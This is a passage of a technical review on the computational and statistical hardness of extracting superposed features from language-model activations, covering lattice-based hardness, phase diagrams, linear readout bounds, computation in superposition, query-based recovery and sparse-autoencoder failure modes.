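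The spectral method is much more robust to noise. If the noise along u is as strong as the feature, the eigenvalue shrinks from −2 to −0.5 (after rescaling the data), and a larger sample can still reveal it. The version of the problem that is hard under the lattice assumption has many parallel clouds, not two. For a single binary feature, recovery is therefore possible with thousands of activations, while known fast methods need millions, which researchers can easily collect. A more serious limitation is that a real layer contains many features. The matrix A has only m eigenvectors, so this method can't separate a million features in 4,096 dimensions.

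### The low-degree conjecture

Lattice reduction solves the planted-vector problem in a range where low-degree and sum-of-squares lower bounds had suggested it was hard. Mao and Wein dropped the lower bound for ±1 vectors from a later version of their paper for this reason. People usually defend such bounds by saying that they apply only to noisy problems, where delicate algebraic methods such as LLL and Gaussian elimination fail.

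Hopkins made this precise in 2018. Let Q be a distribution of pure noise and P a distribution that contains a hidden structure. The *advantage* of polynomials of degree D is the largest value of

|E_P f − E_Q f| / √(Var_Q f)

over all polynomials f of degree at most D. In other words, it measures how far apart P and Q can push the average of f, relative to the random variation of f under Q. Hopkins conjectured that if this advantage stays bounded up to a degree somewhat above the logarithm of the input size, and P is suitably symmetric, then no fast algorithm can reliably distinguish Q from P after a little independent noise.

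The conjecture is false. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) refuted a version about slower algorithms, and *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) refuted the polynomial-time version. Mao constructs random graphs in which any small set of edges looks exactly like coin flips, so the advantage is zero. But a fast test can recognise these graphs by calculating the rank of a certain matrix modulo 2, even after a small fraction of the edges have changed at random.

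Mao's graphs are artificial, but Jia and Vijayaraghavan (2026), in *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery*, found a failure on a more natural problem. It is a special case of finding a low-dimensional subspace that contains an unusual share of the data, which has more in common with feature extraction. The low-degree bounds suggest that no fast algorithm exists, yet a simple one works, even with noise. It relies on how rarely random points fall close to a given subspace. (The problem doesn't meet all of Hopkins's conditions, because its null distribution isn't simple independent noise.)

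Researchers still use the low-degree method. Wein's survey *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) uses "low-degree conjecture" loosely, for the belief that low-degree polynomials match the best fast algorithms on a certain class of problems. *Analysis of Polynomial Threshold Functions on Random Regular Graphs* (2026) acknowledges the refutations but still treats low-degree hardness as convincing, though heuristic, evidence. None of the counterexamples is a noisy sum of random feature directions, so the low-degree bounds may well be right for the linear feature model. But nobody has a general rule for when to trust these bounds, and they are weaker evidence than a reduction from cryptography.

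### Phase diagrams

The results so far concern clusters or a single hidden direction. For whole dictionaries, the most detailed predictions come from statistical physics. *Phase transitions and sample complexity in Bayes-optimal matrix factorization* (Kabashima, Krzakala and colleagues, 2014) gives conjectural predictions for the case where m, d and n grow in fixed proportions and a fixed fraction of the features is active on each input. The feature directions and the strengths of active features are drawn from Gaussian distributions that the algorithm knows.

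Without noise, they predict that the activations determine the dictionary once

n > dm/(m − k)

This is where the nm numbers in the data outnumber the unknowns, which are the md entries of W and the nk strengths of active features. With fewer activations, recovery is impossible.

They then ask what *approximate message passing* can achieve. This fast algorithm repeatedly updates its estimates of the dictionary and the codes, taking the uncertainty of each into account. If it starts with no information about the dictionary, it makes no progress unless

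n > (1 + r)² d²/m

where r is the variance of the noise divided by that of the signal. Suppose there are twice as many features as dimensions, very few of them are active, and there is no noise. Message passing then needs 2d activations, although slightly more than d are enough in principle. Between these numbers, recovery is possible but apparently hard. The hard region widens as more features become active. At 31.7% of the features, message passing can't find the codes even with a known dictionary. Noise makes the transition less abrupt, and with enough noise it disappears. Message passing then does as well as any method could, though no method recovers the dictionary exactly.

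These predictions assume Gaussian strengths. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2024), in *On the phase diagram of extensive-rank symmetric matrix denoising beyond rotational invariance*, study features with the values −1 and 1. Let S be the matrix with n rows and d columns that contains every feature's value on every input. The data are

Y = √(λ/n) SSᵀ + noise

where λ is the signal strength. The dot products between activations would form such a matrix if the feature directions were perpendicular and equally long. When d is proportional to n and λ is low, one can remove some of the noise from Y but can't recover S at all. Above a critical λ, recovering S becomes possible but seems hard, and it stays hard however strong the signal is. There is no easy region.

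The evidence for this hard region comes from simulations with at most 60 inputs. In one test with 40 inputs and 28 features, Barbier and colleagues used a Monte Carlo algorithm, which searches for S by making random changes. When it started from the true S and the signal was strong, it estimated SSᵀ much better than a standard method that only adjusts the eigenvalues of Y. From a random start it did worse than the standard method, and averaging the results of 32 random starts only matched that method. This shows that one kind of search gets stuck, which is weaker evidence than a lower bound for a whole class of algorithms.

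The result also depends on having few inputs per feature, since the hard region disappears for features of this kind if the number of features stays fixed while n grows. Kueng and Tropp's polynomial-time algorithm is consistent with the diagram because it needs about d²/2 activations, far more than a fixed multiple of d. Barbier and colleagues also found that the earlier theory, including that of Kabashima and colleagues, neglects correlations that matter at low signal strength, though it seems correct where S can be recovered.

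*Graphical model for factorization and completion of relatively high rank tensors* (2025) also treats values of −1 and 1, but assumes only a sparse sample of the matrix entries is available. Its phase diagram has a region where message passing learns nothing and regions where it does better than guessing but falls short of the best possible estimate. With too little data, message passing can't recover the factors perfectly even without noise. The diagram also has an easy region, which the diagram of Barbier and colleagues lacks, so binary values alone don't determine whether factorisation is hard.

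### Where a language-model layer might fall

We can insert plausible numbers into the two formulas for dictionary learning. The table assumes 4,096 dimensions, 100 active features and no noise.

| Number of features d | Activations needed in principle | Activations needed by message passing |
|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 67,000 | 1 million |
| 1 million | 1 million | 244 million |
| 4.1 million | 4.2 million | 4.1 billion |
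| 10 million | 10 million | 24 billion |

With a few billion activations, recovery would be in the easy region if the layer had a million features and in the apparently hard region if it had ten million. The third row corresponds to Elhage and colleagues' guess that the dictionary is a thousand times larger than the layer, and it lies close to the boundary. Noise with the same variance as the signal would quadruple the last column. Researchers can partly overcome this kind of hardness by recording more activations. But "easy" only means polynomial time. With a million features and 244 million activations, message passing would have to track about 2 × 10¹⁴ entries of the codes.

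These numbers could easily be wrong by a large factor, because the formulas assume that k is proportional to d. If k is far below √m (64 in this layer), the grouping algorithm of Arora, Ge and Moitra may succeed with fewer activations than message passing would need. SAE estimates are not enough to determine whether k is that small in a real layer.

In these formulas, researchers know m and choose n, but nobody has measured d or k. The value of r is also unknown, because the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct may contain features as well as noise.

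The formulas also treat all features as equally common. In the second row of the table, each feature is active on one input in 10,000, or about 24,000 times in 244 million activations. A feature active on one input in a hundred million would occur only two or three times in that sample. The phase diagrams don't show how much data it would take to recover such a feature, or whether a method could recover the common features without recovering the rare one.

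## Whether the network's own computation makes its features easier to find

Phase diagrams and lower bounds treat activations as data from a random source and don't account for how the network uses them. In a trained network, later layers take the activations as input, and to use a feature they must first extract it with a small amount of computation. Some researchers conclude from this that the features that matter can't be hard to infer.

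Elhage and colleagues gave a simple version of the argument. A typical layer is a linear function followed by a nonlinearity, so a neuron can pick out a linearly represented feature in one step. The argument also works for features that take several layers to extract, because the network extracts them within one forward pass, and anyone with a copy of the network can run the same steps. Inferring the features that a network uses, given its weights, therefore can't be NP-hard unless P = NP. The copy repeats the network's mistakes, but an explanation of the network's behaviour has to account for those too.

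This shows that some readout takes little computation, but not that anyone can find it. With Gaussian pancakes, a neuron whose input weights equal the hidden direction u computes the hidden coordinate with one dot product. Someone who has only samples has to find u first, which the lattice reductions suggest is hard. Training does find readouts in real networks, but its task is easier than the researcher's because it adjusts the feature directions together with the neurons that read them, and it can use the prediction error at every step.

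The argument also doesn't cover features that a layer stores but no later layer uses. Explaining the output doesn't require finding these features, but they matter to someone who wants to know what information an activation contains, for instance because the network might learn to use it with further training.

### How many dimensions a linear readout needs

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. *Linear representation* means that x = Wz. *Linear accessibility* means that every feature j also has a reading vector bⱼ such that

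|bⱼ · Wz − zⱼ| < ε for every code z with at most k active features

They prove that some dictionary with on the order of k² log d dimensions achieves this, and that no dictionary with fewer than about (k²/log k) log(d/k) dimensions can.

The first proof gives each feature a random direction and uses that same direction to read it. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, then k active features can't disturb a reading by more than ε. The second proof uses the table of all d² products bᵢ · wⱼ, which has diagonal entries close to 1 and rank at most m. A theorem by Alon shows that a table with such a diagonal needs a high rank if all its other entries are small. So when m is too low, every large group of features contains a pair that interferes noticeably. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then implies that some feature gets interference from at least 2k others. At least k of these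 push its reading in the same direction, and turning on those k makes the reading wrong.

Sparse optimisation, such as basis pursuit, needs only about k log(d/k) dimensions. The table compares the formulas for a million features with 50 active, using natural logarithms and leaving out constants.

| Method | Formula | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readout, sufficient | k² log d | 34,500 |
| Linear readout, necessary | (k²/log k) log(d/k) | 6,300 |
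| Sparse optimisation | k log(d/k) | 500 |

The constants can be large. For readings accurate to within ½, the proof of the sufficient condition needs about 550,000 dimensions, more than half the number of features.

The lower bound still holds for binary features, even if the readout only has to separate "on" from "off" with a threshold. It also holds if the readout adds a bias and an increasing activation function such as ReLU. If a single neuron had to be able to read each feature on every possible sparse input, a layer with a few thousand dimensions could therefore hold far fewer features than compressed sensing allows.

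But a network only has to do well on the inputs it receives. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, fixes the set of active features and chooses the directions at random. Without noise, all d readings are then accurate to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2d/δ)

This grows with k instead of k². For a million features with 50 active, an error below ½ and a 1% chance of failure, it gives about 7,600 dimensions, including the constant.

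Even this is cautious. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions and random directions, 50 active features disturb each reading by about √(50/4,096), or 0.11. With a threshold of 0.5, about three of the million features would wrongly appear to be on for each input. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would reduce this to about one error in 30 inputs, because inactive features vastly outnumber active ones and most errors are therefore false alarms. Linear readout is thus plausible on typical inputs at the size of a real layer, although it must fail on some inputs.

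Correlations between real features can help or hurt recovery. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December". If their directions are similar, each feature raises the reading of the other. This is usually correct because the two tend to occur together, but it is a mistake in a text about Christmas in July.

Nonlinear readouts can also help on typical inputs. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls a superposition linear if a linear decoder can recover the feature and non-linear if it can't. Shi and colleagues discuss a case with two features in one dimension. If their directions are 1 and −1, ReLU(x) recovers one and ReLU(−x) recovers the other, unless the features are active together. As the features become rarer, the share of their variance that these readouts leave unexplained goes to zero, while every linear decoder leaves at least half unexplained. This doesn't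 contradict the lower bound, which covers every combination of k active features, including the rare ones.

Several layers can do more than a single neuron. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement iterative algorithms for sparse recovery, so a network could pack features too densely for any linear readout and still use them. The readability argument would still hold, but a researcher who searched only for linear readouts would miss these features.

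### Computing with overlapping features

A layer with a few thousand neurons can't have a separate neuron for each of a million features, so most neurons have to respond to many features. To explain how a network might still use the features individually, theorists study the simple task of computing the logical AND of pairs of binary features.

A threshold that separates "on" from "off" for each feature may not be enough to compute the AND of two features. Suppose each feature's reading is between −5 and 0.4 when the feature is off and between 0.6 and 6 when it is on. The sum of the two readings may then be 6.4 when only one feature is on and 1.2 when both are. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* therefore requires every reading to be within ε of 0 (off) or 1 (on). If ε is below ¼, the sum exceeds 1.5 exactly when both features are on. The paper also proves that features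 with only a separating threshold can be arranged so that their AND isn't separable even after a layer of ReLU neurons.

The paper's main construction computes the AND of every pair of features at once. Each neuron adds up a small random subset of the features, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it fires when at least two features in its subset are on. Averaging the outputs of all neurons whose subsets contain both features 1 and 2 approximates the AND of those two features. If features 1 and 5 are on and feature 2 is off, a few of these neurons still fire because their subsets also contain feature 5, but most don't, so the average stays near zero.

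This works even when the input features are themselves in superposition. The number of neurons is then about d^(2/3) according to the paper's abstract and about √d according to its theorem, apart from logarithmic factors, which are too large to ignore at realistic sizes. In the version without superposed inputs, the number of neurons is proportional to (log d)⁸, which exceeds a billion for a million features. The result describes very large networks and gives little indication of how many ANDs a present-day layer could compute.

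A wide layer with weights drawn from a normal distribution also makes the AND of every pair of features readable, although nothing uses any of these ANDs. For features 1 and 2, a readout can add the activations of neurons where the two features' weights have the same sign and subtract the activations of those where the signs differ. When both features are on, they reinforce each other in the first group and partly cancel in the second, so the result is positive on average. When at most one is on, the groups balance. So although a feature must be easy to read for the network to use it, finding that a feature is easy to read isn't evidence that the network uses it.

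*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates more exactly how many dimensions the input needs. The calculation assumes random directions and random sets of k active features. Each pair of features has its own output unit, which adds the two readings and applies a threshold. The table shows the required number of dimensions when log k is negligible compared with log d, then the value from the paper's more detailed formula for a million features with 50 active.

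| Requirement | Threshold fixed at 1.5 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors goes to zero | 16 k log d (14,200) | 4 k log d (9,800) |
| Probability of any error goes to zero | 8 k log d (13,000) | 2 k log d (9,300) |

The requirements differ because the pairs share readings. If one inactive feature has an unusually high reading, many ANDs that involve it fail at the same time, so such readings can be rare and still keep the expected number of errors high. For a million features, the four values are much closer together than the factors from 2 to 16 suggest. All four exceed 4,096, but they apply to a layer that must compute the AND of all 500 billion pairs correctly, and a real network presumably needs only a tiny fraction of these pairs.

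*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that a network with m neurons can compute at most on the order of m²/log m features such as these ANDs, whereas the number of features it can store grows exponentially with m. The proof counts the bits needed to specify which ANDs to compute. Identifying one pair among a million features takes about 39 bits, and a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of 16-bit weights contains about 268 million bits, so it can specify at most about 7 million ANDs. This limit doesn't apply to the construction that computes all pairs, because it doesn't have to select any and because the vectors that read its results aren't part of the layer.

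Adler and Shavit also give a construction that nearly reaches the limit, using on the order of √d log d neurons to compute d ANDs without errors. It assumes that only a few input features are active at once. Allowing k active features multiplies the number of neurons by about k2ᵏ log d, which is more than 10¹⁷ for k = 50. The lower bound is more relevant to feature extraction because it limits d. With 7 million features, Kabashima and colleagues' formula for message passing gives about 12 billion activations, a large but feasible number. But the lower bound covers a single matrix, and an activation can contain features from many earlier layers. The bound also assumes that the network could have computed any selection of pairs. Features that follow a regular pattern need fewer bits, so there could be more of them.

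### Discrete concepts with continuous coefficients

These constructions assume that a binary feature contributes either nothing or a fixed vector. Training to predict the next token may lead to a different encoding. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that hidden discrete concepts, such as topic or sentiment, generate both a text and its next token. They then derive what the final layer of a language model must represent to predict that token correctly:

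x ≈ A [log p(c | text)] + b

The bracket contains the log-probability of each combination c of concept values, given the text. A is a matrix and b is a constant vector.

With 20 on/off concepts there are already about a million combinations. The formula becomes much simpler if we add the assumption that the concepts are independent given the text. The log-probability of a combination is then a sum over concepts, and since each row of A adds up to zero, only the log-odds remain:

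x ≈ Σⱼ wⱼ ln( pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ) ) + b

Here pⱼ is the probability that concept j is present. This is the linear feature model again, with log-odds in place of on/off values. If the concept is "the text is in French", its coefficient is 0 when the probability is 50%, 2.2 at 90%, 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%. A feature can therefore be either present or absent while its coefficient in the activation varies continuously with the evidence.

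Algorithms that look for two-valued readings would find none here, even with fewer features than dimensions. The coefficients also may not be sparse, because a concept that is almost certainly absent has a large negative coefficient rather than a coefficient of zero. The constant b can absorb these negative values if the log-odds of absent concepts are about the same in most texts, but not if they vary between, say, −5 and −10. A unit with graded strengths doesn't necessarily represent a continuous quantity, because the strength may measure confidence that a concept is present.

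Liu and colleagues report that results on simulated data and on the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek model families agree with their theory. The theorem assumes that training has reached the true next-token probabilities, and it covers only the last layer. It also requires the text and next token together to almost determine the concepts. To keep the error small, single tokens must carry little information about the concepts. This condition is harder to accept, because the entries of A come from differences in what single tokens reveal about the concepts, so it shrinks the signal along with the error. The formula plausibly describes what a good predictor needs, but its accuracy is less certain than the theorem suggests.

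### Access to more than activations

A researcher studying an open network can see its weights, compute gradients and choose inputs. The hardness results for learning from samples are proved for learners who can do none of these things.

In the pancake example, the weights reveal u, because it is written in the input weights of the neuron that reads it. With superposition, the weights are less informative, since each neuron reads many features. Even when a neuron reads only one feature, its weights may not reveal that feature's direction. For example, if two features have directions (1,0) and (0.71, 0.71), the vectors (1,−1) and (0,1.41) read them perfectly, yet neither points along its feature's direction. Garg and colleagues construct a more extreme case by adding one long vector to every feature direction and another, nearly perpendicular to it, to every reading vector. The readings barely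 change, but each feature's direction is now almost perpendicular to the vector that reads it, and all the feature directions look alike. They also prove that this can't happen if all the vectors have length close to 1, so limiting their lengths would make weights a better guide to feature directions.

Under cryptographic assumptions, someone can build a network with structure that no efficient algorithm can find, even with access to the weights. This result concerns deliberately designed networks, not ordinarily trained ones.

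The gradient of an output with respect to the activation shows which directions currently affect that output. If the later layers compute a sum of terms aⱼ ReLU(vⱼ · x), the gradient is the sum of the vectors aⱼvⱼ for which vⱼ · x > 0. A collection of gradients therefore follows a linear feature model with exactly binary codes, and separating the directions is again a dictionary-learning problem. Unlike the original activations, the gradients don't contain features that the later layers don't use.

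**Chosen inputs** make this separation easier. If one moves the activation slowly until a single ReLU switches on, the gradient jumps by exactly aⱼvⱼ, which isolates one direction. Earlier algorithms for learning ReLU networks from queries look for such kinks. Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, gives a method that doesn't need them. It applies to any function of the form

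f(x) = Σⱼ σⱼ(vⱼ · x)

where the response functions σⱼ may all be different and must not be too steep. The algorithm may evaluate f, with a small error, at any points it chooses. It runs in polynomial time and recovers every direction vⱼ whose response is noticeably nonlinear, up to sign. There may be more directions than dimensions, and they may overlap heavily, as long as no two are almost identical. Linear responses have to be excluded because v₁ · x + v₂ · x is the same function as (v₁ + v₂) · x.

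The method uses the Fourier transform, which writes f as a combination of waves. A term that depends only on vⱼ · x consists of waves that vary only along vⱼ, so the transform of f is concentrated on a few lines through the origin, one for each direction. The algorithm divides the space of waves into regions, uses queries to estimate how much of f each region contains, discards the nearly empty regions and subdivides the rest. Liu contrasts this with learning from random samples, where lower bounds for statistical-query algorithms suggest that learning takes exponential time even in simpler cases, such as a sum of ReLUs.

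The theorem shows that superposition by itself doesn't make directions impossible to identify or hard to find, provided that one can query f. But the algorithm recovers the directions f depends on, which may differ from the columns of W. If f is a single hidden layer of neurons, the terms of the sum are the neurons, and the algorithm returns their input weights. A researcher with access to the network already has these weights, and wants features because single neurons seldom match them. The result would be more useful if many layers together computed something close to a sum with one term per feature. No theorem implies that they do, and the algorithm tolerates only very small deviations from such a sum.

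*Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) extends learning from queries to multilayer networks whose output is a polynomial of the input. A polynomial of degree q has q + 1 coefficients along any straight line, so q + 1 queries on that line determine the polynomial and all its derivatives along it. The algorithm uses the first and second derivatives to recover the weights of the hidden layers but, as with a single layer, it does not recover the features.

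Researchers usually choose texts or images as inputs to a network, which limits the activations they can produce. They can also insert an arbitrary vector into the middle of the network, but if no real input produces that vector, the network's response may have little to do with its normal operation.

With labels, finding a reading vector becomes a linear programming problem, as in the example of French and English texts, but this works only for features that someone has named. Liu and colleagues propose using readouts trained on labels as an upper bound when judging how well an SAE has recovered known concepts.

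Comparisons are a weaker kind of supervision. In Kumar (2025), *The Complexity of Learning Sparse Superposed Features with Feedback*, a learner tries to reconstruct a dictionary W from the answers of an agent, such as a person or a language model. Given three codes α, β and γ, the agent says whether the activation Wα is closer to Wβ or to Wγ. The answers depend only on the d × d matrix WᵀW, which contains the lengths of the feature directions and the overlaps between them. When the two distances are equal, the comparison gives one linear equation for the entries of this matrix. Because the matrix is symmetric, d(d + 1)/2 − 1 independent equations determine it up to scale.

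If the agent can choose any codes, far fewer comparisons are enough under superposition, because WᵀW then has rank at most m. For rank r, Kumar proves that the number is on the order of

r(r + 1)/2 + (d − r) − 1

For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, this is about 9.4 million, compared with 500 billion for a full-rank matrix. Sparse codes may lose this advantage because only a few features are active at a time, which reveals only a few of the overlaps at once.

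Kumar tested the bounds using an SAE dictionary with 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, from a model trained on chess games. The table shows the correlation between the entries of the recovered and true matrices.

| Type of comparison | Number of comparisons | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Codes chosen to exploit the low rank | 134,912 | 0.94 |
| Chosen codes with at most two active features | 8.4 million | 0.98 |
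| Random sparse codes | 10 million | 0.97 |
| Random sparse codes | 4 million | 0.96 |
| Random sparse codes | 2 million | 0.83 |
| Random sparse codes | 1 million | 0.72 |

In these experiments, the agent was a program that had the true matrix and rescaled codes so that the two distances were exactly equal. A person or language model could hardly judge one such tie, let alone millions. The numbers therefore measure how much information it takes to transmit a dictionary that is already known. Even a perfect copy of WᵀW doesn't locate the features in a real layer, because rotating all the directions together leaves every length and overlap unchanged. The learner also needs some activations with known codes to determine the rotation.

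## What practical methods recover from activations

When a sparse autoencoder returns the wrong features, gradient descent may have stopped at a poor solution, a one-layer encoder may be unable to compute the right codes, or a wrong dictionary may score better on the objective than the right one. More computing power helps with the search and can make a better encoder feasible, but it doesn't help if the objective favors the wrong dictionary. Researchers need to know the true features to tell these causes apart reliably, so in practice they use synthetic activations.

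### Locating the fault

If an SAE trained on synthetic activations has learned a wrong dictionary, one can put the true dictionary into its decoder, train a new encoder for it, and compare the two losses at the same sparsity. If the true dictionary gives a lower loss, gradient descent did not find a better solution that the same architecture can represent. If it doesn't, one can replace the encoder with a slower method that looks for the best code for each activation separately.

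| Loss of the true dictionary | Fault | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Below the SAE's, with a one-layer encoder | Search | Better starting points, other optimisers, more training |
| Below the SAE's, but only with a slower encoder | Encoder | More layers, or optimisation for each activation |
| Not below the SAE's with any encoder | Objective | A different loss, or information beyond the activations |

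In the example where one unit responds to two features and another unit is dead, the SAE has a loss of 1 and the true dictionary has a loss of 0, so the search failed to find the better dictionary. In the hierarchy of "dog" and "animal", the failure comes from the objective, because the merged dictionary has a lower penalty than the true one.

A lower loss with the new encoder shows that the original training did not reach the minimum. Failing to find a lower loss is inconclusive, because training the new encoder can also stop at a suboptimal solution. An SAE can have the right dictionary and still return wrong codes, so one has to compare both its dictionary and its codes with the true ones.

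### One step or many

Sparse coding can start with every feature off and then repeat two operations. It changes the code in the direction that lowers the squared error fastest, and then applies a rule that keeps the code sparse. Starting from zero, the change is proportional to the dot products of the activation with the feature directions. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, in *AbsTopK*, showed that stopping after a single round gives the common SAE encoders, which differ only in their sparsity rule:

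- ReLU subtracts a fixed amount from every entry and sets negative results to zero.
- JumpReLU leaves entries above a learned threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero.
- TopK keeps the k largest entries.

BatchTopK keeps the largest entries across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more active units than others.

A single round can give the wrong code even with only two features. Suppose their directions are (1,0) and (0.8, 0.6), and only feature 1 is on, at strength 1. The dot products are 1 and 0.8, so feature 2 also appears to be on. *Matching pursuit*, a greedy method, selects the feature with the largest dot product, subtracts its contribution and repeats this on what is left. Subtracting feature 1 leaves nothing, so the code is correct. An SAE can also solve this example by learning encoder weights that differ from the feature directions, since two dimensions are enough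 to separate two features, but under superposition no choice of weights works for every code.

The extra computation that slower encoders need is not prohibitive. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions and 65,536 hidden units, a one-layer encoder takes about 268 million multiplications per activation. An iterative method multiplies by the dictionary and its transpose in every round, so 100 rounds take about 54 billion multiplications. On hardware that performs 10¹⁴ multiplications a second, encoding a billion activations would take 45 minutes with the one-layer encoder and about six days with the iterative method. A simple version of matching pursuit with 50 active features would take a day and a half.

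K-means is even simpler than an SAE but suits only data with one active feature at a time. It can still produce interpretable directions. O'Neill and colleagues mention a 2023 study of vision networks in which k-means scored higher than SAEs on interpretability measures.

### The amortisation gap

O'Neill and colleagues proved that a one-layer ReLU encoder can't compute every sparse code under superposition, even where compressed sensing could. The proof is short. Without an offset, the encoder's output is

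ẑ = ReLU(Bz), where B = EW

and B is a d × d matrix. Suppose only feature j is on, at strength 1. For the output to be correct, the entry Bⱼⱼ must be 1 and all the other entries in column j must be zero or negative. Now turn on feature i as well, also at strength 1. Output i is then 1 + Bᵢⱼ, and it has to equal 1, so Bᵢⱼ must be zero. The same holds for every pair, so B is the identity matrix, which has rank d. But B is the product of a matrix with m columns and a matrix with m rows, so its rank is at most m, which is less than d.

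The theorem shows that exact recovery must fail for some codes with two or more active features, but it does not bound the size or frequency of the errors. O'Neill and colleagues point out that it is therefore compatible with earlier theorems in which a one-layer encoder succeeds with high probability on random codes.

The argument also depends on recovering exact strengths from a ReLU. If features are either on or off and each hidden unit outputs 1 whenever its reading exceeds ½, a single layer can recover every sparse code. Let μ be the largest overlap between two unit-length feature directions, and suppose at most k features are active. An inactive feature then has a reading of at most kμ, and an active one has a reading of at least 1 − (k − 1)μ, so the threshold separates them if kμ is below ½. This is almost the same condition as Donoho and Elad's for basis pursuit, so there need not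 be an amortisation gap for on/off features with little overlap.

O'Neill and colleagues then measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. They compared an SAE to a multilayer perceptron (MLP) encoder, sparse coding, and an SAE whose codes they recomputed by optimisation after training. They scored each method by matching each true feature to a learned one and averaging the correlations between the matched pairs.

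| Known in advance | Result |
|---|---|
| True codes, used as training targets | An MLP with 1,024 hidden units scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder |
| True dictionary | MLPs scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE encoder, and optimising each code scored highest |
| Neither | Sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the other methods on codes; SAEs with and without optimised codes scored about the same |

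Training on the true codes involves no dictionary or reconstruction loss, so the gap between the two encoders is a failure of inference. The gap was slightly larger with 1,000 features, 20 of them active, in 200 dimensions. The experiment with a known dictionary also suggests that the problem is in the encoder.

When neither the codes nor the dictionary was known, optimising the codes for the SAE's learned dictionary hardly improved on the SAE's own encoder. Optimising them had helped a great deal with the true dictionary, so the learned dictionary must have been a large part of the problem. Its directions matched the true ones about 10% less well than those learned by sparse coding or the MLP, which suggests that a weak encoder also leads to a worse dictionary during training. O'Neill and colleagues didn't compare the loss of the true dictionary with that of the trained one in this setting,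 so the experiment doesn't show whether training failed to minimise the loss or whether minimising the loss gives the wrong dictionary.

The comparisons with sparse coding may also overstate the gap. The strengths come from a normal distribution, so half are negative, and a ReLU can't output negative numbers. An encoder that returned every positive strength perfectly and missed every negative one would have a correlation of about 0.73 with the true code. This doesn't affect the comparison between SAE and MLP encoders if both end in a ReLU.

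The same methods gave a different ranking on the language model GPT-2 Small. O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries with 16,896 directions on 768-dimensional activations from layer 9. They measured interpretability by having one copy of GPT-4o describe a feature and another predict from that description where the feature would be active.

| Encoder | Relative squared error | Active units | Median interpretability (F1) |
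|---|---|---|---|
| One layer (SAE) | 0.061 | 36 | about 0.6 |
| MLP | 0.055 | 31 | 0.83 |
| Iterative, 100 steps | 0.070 | 19, ignoring tiny values | about 0.6 |

The MLP reconstructed the activations better than the SAE while using fewer active units, as expected if the SAE's one-layer encoder were a bottleneck. The MLP's features were also easier to interpret, which is some evidence against the worry that stronger encoders find unnatural features. However, sparse coding, which did best on synthetic data, had the highest error on these activations. O'Neill and colleagues attribute this to poor tuning of the iterative method, which would be a failure of search, but they couldn't check this without knowing the true features.

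### Binary hidden units

If the true features are on or off, it seems natural to restrict the hidden units in the same way, but such units are hard to train. A step function is flat everywhere except at its threshold, so it gives gradient descent no direction to move in.

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, 2025) used a *straight-through* gradient. The network computes its output with the step function, but training calculates the gradient as if the step were a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve. A standard sigmoid's derivative is 0.25 at the threshold and about 0.007 at a distance of 5, so units far from the threshold hardly change. Quirke and colleagues stretched the curve by a factor of 2, which made training more stable.

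In the binary SAE, TopK first selects k units, and every selected unit with a positive value outputs 1. Another version divides the units into k groups and switches on the strongest unit in each, so each group behaves like one discrete feature with many possible values. This allows a different gradient estimate, Gumbel-Softmax, which improved reconstruction. It adds random noise to the choice within each group and replaces the choice with a smooth approximation.

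Most of Quirke and colleagues' experiments used *transcoders*, which have the same architecture as SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. On the small language model SmolLM2-135M, binary units were easier to interpret on average than continuous ones, but replacing part of the model with a binary transcoder harmed its next-token predictions more than using a continuous one. The most active binary unit fired on over half of all tokens, whereas no continuous unit fired on more than 10%. The binary units that fired very often were hard to interpret, and when the researchers weighted each unit by how often it fires, continuous transcoders were slightly easier to interpret.

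Quirke and colleagues suspect that these frequent units carry information that a continuous unit would store in weak activations. This would make sense if the coefficients are graded, like the log-odds that Liu and colleagues derived for the last layer. A binary dictionary would then need several units to approximate one coefficient, just as it takes several binary digits to approximate a number. If so, the objective is at fault, because it forces the codes to be binary when the coefficients are graded.

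Binary units did better at detecting known concepts. In a test that used a few units to classify texts, binary transcoders scored 66.9 in layer 9, against 60.3 for continuous ones. (Quirke and colleagues write that binary transcoders did worse before fine-tuning, but in their table of results this is true only of the first of four layers.)

The clearest search failure came from the optimiser. With Adam, the standard choice, the binary SAEs stopped using nearly all their units. Quirke and colleagues avoided this by switching to the Signum optimiser.

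Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, also use a sigmoid gradient but control sparsity differently. Instead of limiting the number of active units on each input, they compute how often each unit fires in a batch and add the penalty

−Σⱼ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

where pⱼ is the firing rate of unit j. Another penalty discourages units from firing together. Cho and colleagues report that this avoids overly frequent units and yields more interpretable features than the other autoencoders they tested. Penalising joint firing could cause trouble with features that belong together, however, such as "dog" and "animal".

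The autoencoder was tested on synthetic data. Each data point was the sum of a random subset of r perpendicular directions, with each direction included with probability one half. Each point therefore contains r bits of information, and the trained autoencoder's estimate came close to r. But this doesn't show that it found the directions. Under the formula above, a unit that is on half the time contributes only half a bit, so r units that matched the true features would give an estimate of r/2. Either the published formula omits a term or the trained units differ from the true features. The test also doesn't cover superposition, because the directions are perpendicular.

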